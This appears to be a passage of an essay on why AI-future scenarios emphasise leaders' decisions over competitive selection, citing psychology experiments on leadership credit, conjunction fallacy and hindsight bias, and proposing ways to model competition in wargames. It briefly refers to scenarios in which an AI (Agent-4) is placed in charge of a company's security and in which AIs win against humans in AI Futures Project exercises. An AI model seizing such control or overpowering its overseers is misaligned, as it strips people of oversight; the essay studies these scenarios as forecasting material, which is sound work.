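Two of the factors CFG left out were rapid uptake of AI and job losses. It classified both as "downstream" because it thought they depended largely on AI's capabilities and other factors already on the list. This is a reasonable way to keep the list short, but on a selection account widespread use is also a cause, since each company that delegates to AI puts pressure on others to do the same. CFG also deliberately left out most day-to-day disruption and changes within particular industries, which are what the pump makers' story describes.

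### Giving leaders the credit

Readers may also find decisions more convincing than they should. In *The Romance of Leadership* (1985), the management researchers James Meindl, Sanford Ehrlich and Janet Dukerich argued that people exaggerate how much leaders affect companies. They studied *Wall Street Journal* headlines about 34 large American companies from 1972 to 1982 and found that the proportion referring to a company's leadership tended to rise with its performance. In later experiments, students read short accounts of a company's results and rated the possible causes. They gave the leader more of the credit or blame when results had risen or fallen a lot than when they had changed little.

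The students may have been right, because an exceptional leader could well produce exceptional results. A better test is an experiment in which the real cause is known. In *The Illusion of Leadership* (2001), Roberto Weber, Colin Camerer and colleagues used a game in which everyone does best if all choose a high number, but a single low choice hurts the whole group. Small groups usually succeed in all choosing high, while large ones rarely do. After a few rounds, the researchers picked a group member at random to give a speech urging everyone to choose high.

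As expected, small groups mostly succeeded and large groups failed. Participants nonetheless credited the leaders of the small groups and blamed those of the large ones. In a second experiment, large groups were more likely to vote to replace their leader, even though a new leader would face the same problem.

Restraint is likewise harder to maintain among ten AI labs than among three, however careful each lab is. If an agreement among ten labs collapsed, readers might blame the negotiator, although the same person could easily have succeeded with three.

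### When more detail seems more likely

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested how detail affects professional forecasters in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). Their subjects were 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together.

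The combination can't be more probable than the suspension alone, since every future that contains both events also contains the suspension. But an invasion would explain the suspension, which makes it easier to imagine. Likewise, a reader might think an American company is fairly unlikely to withdraw its best AI model, yet find it plausible that the company will do so after a leaked memo, a public outcry and a 6–4 vote.

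No forecaster contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version of the question. Gary Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin (2010), in *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*, studied the same error with another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, which asks whether a politically active woman called Linda is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. About 58 per cent of people working alone chose the feminist bank teller, which cannot be the more likely of the two. The share fell to about a third when people were offered a small payment for the right answer, and to about a tenth when they could also discuss the problem in groups of three. Readers who discuss a scenario with others may therefore be less likely to make the error than those who read it alone.

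Vivid detail can help selection stories too, and the Production Web has plenty of it. But a selection account usually claims that many different routes lead to the same place, and people tend to misjudge such claims. In *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* (1973), the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel had people choose between bets on drawing coloured marbles. The first paid if they drew a red marble seven times in a row, putting it back each time, from a bag that was 90 per cent red. The second paid if they drew red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10 per cent red. Most people preferred the first bet to an even bet, and an even bet to the second. But the chance of winning the first is 0.9⁷, or 48 per cent, while the chance of winning the second is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52 per cent.

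A scenario with one path resembles the seven in a row, because every step has to happen. A claim that AI could displace people through management, engineering, banking or any of several other routes resembles the seven tries. A reader comparing how likely one story of each kind seems could overrate the first and underrate the second. The remedy is to estimate the chance of each route and combine the estimates, without treating the routes as independent if the same law or technical obstacle could block them all.

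### Which events people imagine otherwise

When something goes wrong, people find some of the events that led to it much easier to mentally undo than others. In *Temporal Order and the Perceived Mutability of Events* (1990), Dale Miller and Saku Gunasegaram described two men who would each win $1,000 if their coins landed the same way up. Jones tossed heads, then Cooper tossed tails. About nine in ten people found it easier to imagine Cooper's toss coming out differently, although changing either toss would have won them both the money.

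When people imagine how events could have gone differently, they also tend to undo things that somebody chose. In *Event Controllability in Counterfactual Thinking* (1991), Vittorio Girotto, Paolo Legrenzi and Antonio Rizzo had people read about a man who gets home too late to save his wife. Several things delay him, including a fallen tree and a stop at a bar. When readers were asked how the story might have gone differently, they mostly removed the stop at the bar.

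The October vote in *AI 2027* comes late and is plainly a choice, so readers would find it easy to imagine the vote going the other way. OpenBrain's decision a month earlier to put Agent-4 in charge of the company's security may have mattered as much, but it reads like routine administration.

Later experiments suggest that this pattern depends on point of view. *Postdecisional Counterfactual Thinking by Actors and Readers* (Girotto et al., 2007) compared people who read about someone failing at a task with people who had made the same choice and failed themselves. Readers wished the character had chosen differently, while those who had failed tended to wish the task had been different, for example, easier. If AI companies are similar, outsiders who read about a reckless release will say that the chief executive should have refused, and the chief executive will talk about the competition.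 Both could be sincere, and the experiments cannot show which of them is right about the cause.

These studies were about company results, marbles, coin tosses and Cold War diplomacy, so applying them to AI scenarios is an inference. The wide readership of *AI 2027* doesn't settle the matter, because a well-known blogger helped write it and it had an unusual amount of technical detail, which may also have attracted readers. A direct test would randomly give readers one of two versions of a scenario with the same outcome and length. In one version a committee would vote for the outcome, and in the other it would result from many companies copying each other. If readers of the committee version thought the outcome was much more likely, that would show the preference these studies suggest.

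### The case for writing about decisions

Even if readers are biased, writers have good reasons to put decisions in their stories. A minister can vote on a treaty but not on how fast companies copy each other, and CFG chose its factors with policymakers in mind. Rehearsing a choice can also help, even if the choice makes little difference in the long run. In RAND's cyberattack exercise, participants found that they favoured incompatible responses depending on whether China, terrorists or a rogue AI was to blame. They concluded that the government needed secure backup communications, a plan made in advance and a faster way to identify the attacker, all of which would be useful whichever account of the AI transition is right.

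The danger is that people assume the moment when they can act will also decide the outcome. A minister might achieve more by changing liability law, which is also a decision but a less dramatic one, than by preparing for a vote that may never take place.

Concrete stories are also easier to check. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that specific predictions let people work out years later who was right. They point to Kokotajlo's August 2021 scenario, which got many things wrong but correctly predicted American export controls on AI chips, training runs costing $100 million and models that reason step by step. Most of these correct predictions were about trends in the technology rather than choices by particular people. *AI 2027* likewise bases its forecast up to 2026 largely on extending trends, and warns that the later part, which contains the vote, is much less certain. Readers will eventually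 learn whether such a vote takes place, but not what would have happened if two members had changed sides.

The best defence of decision-centred scenarios is that a few people may hold the power to steer AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this power is very unequally distributed, partly because the best models need so much computing power. In one recent exercise with the AI Futures Project, the five largest AI factions controlled around 90 per cent of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. If the real world looks like that, a scenario with five or six characters leaves out very little. But the designers largely decided how to divide the computing power before anyone played, so the exercise can't confirm that the real division is similar.

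### How selection stories mislead

Selection stories encourage their own mistakes, such as seeing whatever happened as inevitable. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this tendency in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and asked them to estimate the chances of four possible outcomes. People who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average, while those told that the British had won said the account made that outcome 57 per cent likely. Those told that the Gurkhas had won put a Gurkha victory at 38 per cent, compared with 21 per cent among people who did not know the result. Later researchers have replicated the finding.

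Competition is especially easy to use in this way. A writer can explain that the market rewards speed if pump makers hand their purchasing to AI, or that it rewards reliability if they go back to human buyers. The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made a similar complaint in *The Spandrels of San Marco* (1979), accusing colleagues of assuming that every feature of an animal was an adaptation and of inventing another explanation when one failed.

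A selection account is testable when it specifies in advance what competition rewards and how quickly the winners should spread. In the simulated arithmetic market, the payment rules specified both, so the results could have contradicted the theory. For real companies, comparing crowded and sheltered markets would be a fair test, as long as the writer cannot decide after seeing the results that the sheltered firms were also under pressure.

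Selection stories offer executives a tempting excuse, because executives benefit when everyone believes that any company would have done the same. It is less clear whether such talk makes people behave worse. Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler reported in *The Value of Believing in Free Will* (2008) that students cheated more after reading that free will is an illusion, but later attempts to repeat the finding failed. Even if the excuse doesn't change how executives behave, it can still influence what the public demands.

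Selection stories can also hide the people who set the terms of the competition, such as the researchers who wrote the payment rules for the arithmetic market.

### Putting competition into a scenario

Exercise designers could include selection by adding a few rules. After each turn, for example, the facilitator might move customers towards the companies with the cheapest or most useful AI. The company with the fewest customers would then close, and a new company would replace it, starting with a modified copy of the leader's strategy that its players could change later. To fit several years of competition into an afternoon, the group could play routine quarters in a few minutes and slow down only when somebody wanted to do something unusual.

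A computer simulation could handle many more companies. A writer could give the sixty pump makers different costs, managers and attitudes to AI, and run the simulation a thousand times. In some runs, the writer could replace a cautious chief executive with an enthusiast, and in others keep the same people but reduce the advantage of delegating. The scenario could report how often each change affected the outcome, rather than describe a single future. The results would still depend on the writer's assumptions about costs and imitation, but readers could see those assumptions and change them.

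Human players can also run a story again with the actors swapped. Critch did something similar on paper with the Production Web, and the leaders in Jones and Olken's study were swapped by accident. A participant in two of the AI Futures Project's exercises described such a swap. In one exercise, the American government was unusually competent and worried about AI, and the humans won easily after securing a pause. In the other, the Chinese government had those qualities instead, and the AIs won easily. Judging by these two exercises, a cautious leader made a great difference in Washington but not in Beijing. The participant thought China had too little computing power and influence to persuade an American government that was ahead and unwilling to stop.

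Two games are far too few to establish that, particularly since the AI's goals varied at random. Kokotajlo also thought that the Chinese side could have played more boldly. If the true chance of disaster were 60 per cent with an ordinary American president and 30 per cent with a cautious one, 20 games of each version would give a standard error for the difference of √(0.6 × 0.4/20 + 0.3 × 0.7/20), or 15 percentage points. The real difference of 30 points would be only twice the standard error, barely enough to distinguish it from chance. To detect a difference of 10 points equally well, designers would need nearly 200 games of each version.

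Repeating a scenario with human players takes a lot of time. In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) needed 119 participants to run a RAND scenario about an AI-generated virus ten times. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of exercises, but they cover different crises. AI agents could play the same scenario thousands of times at much lower cost. However, if all the agents ran on the same model, they might make the same choices in every seat for reasons unrelated to competition, and swapping them would show very little.
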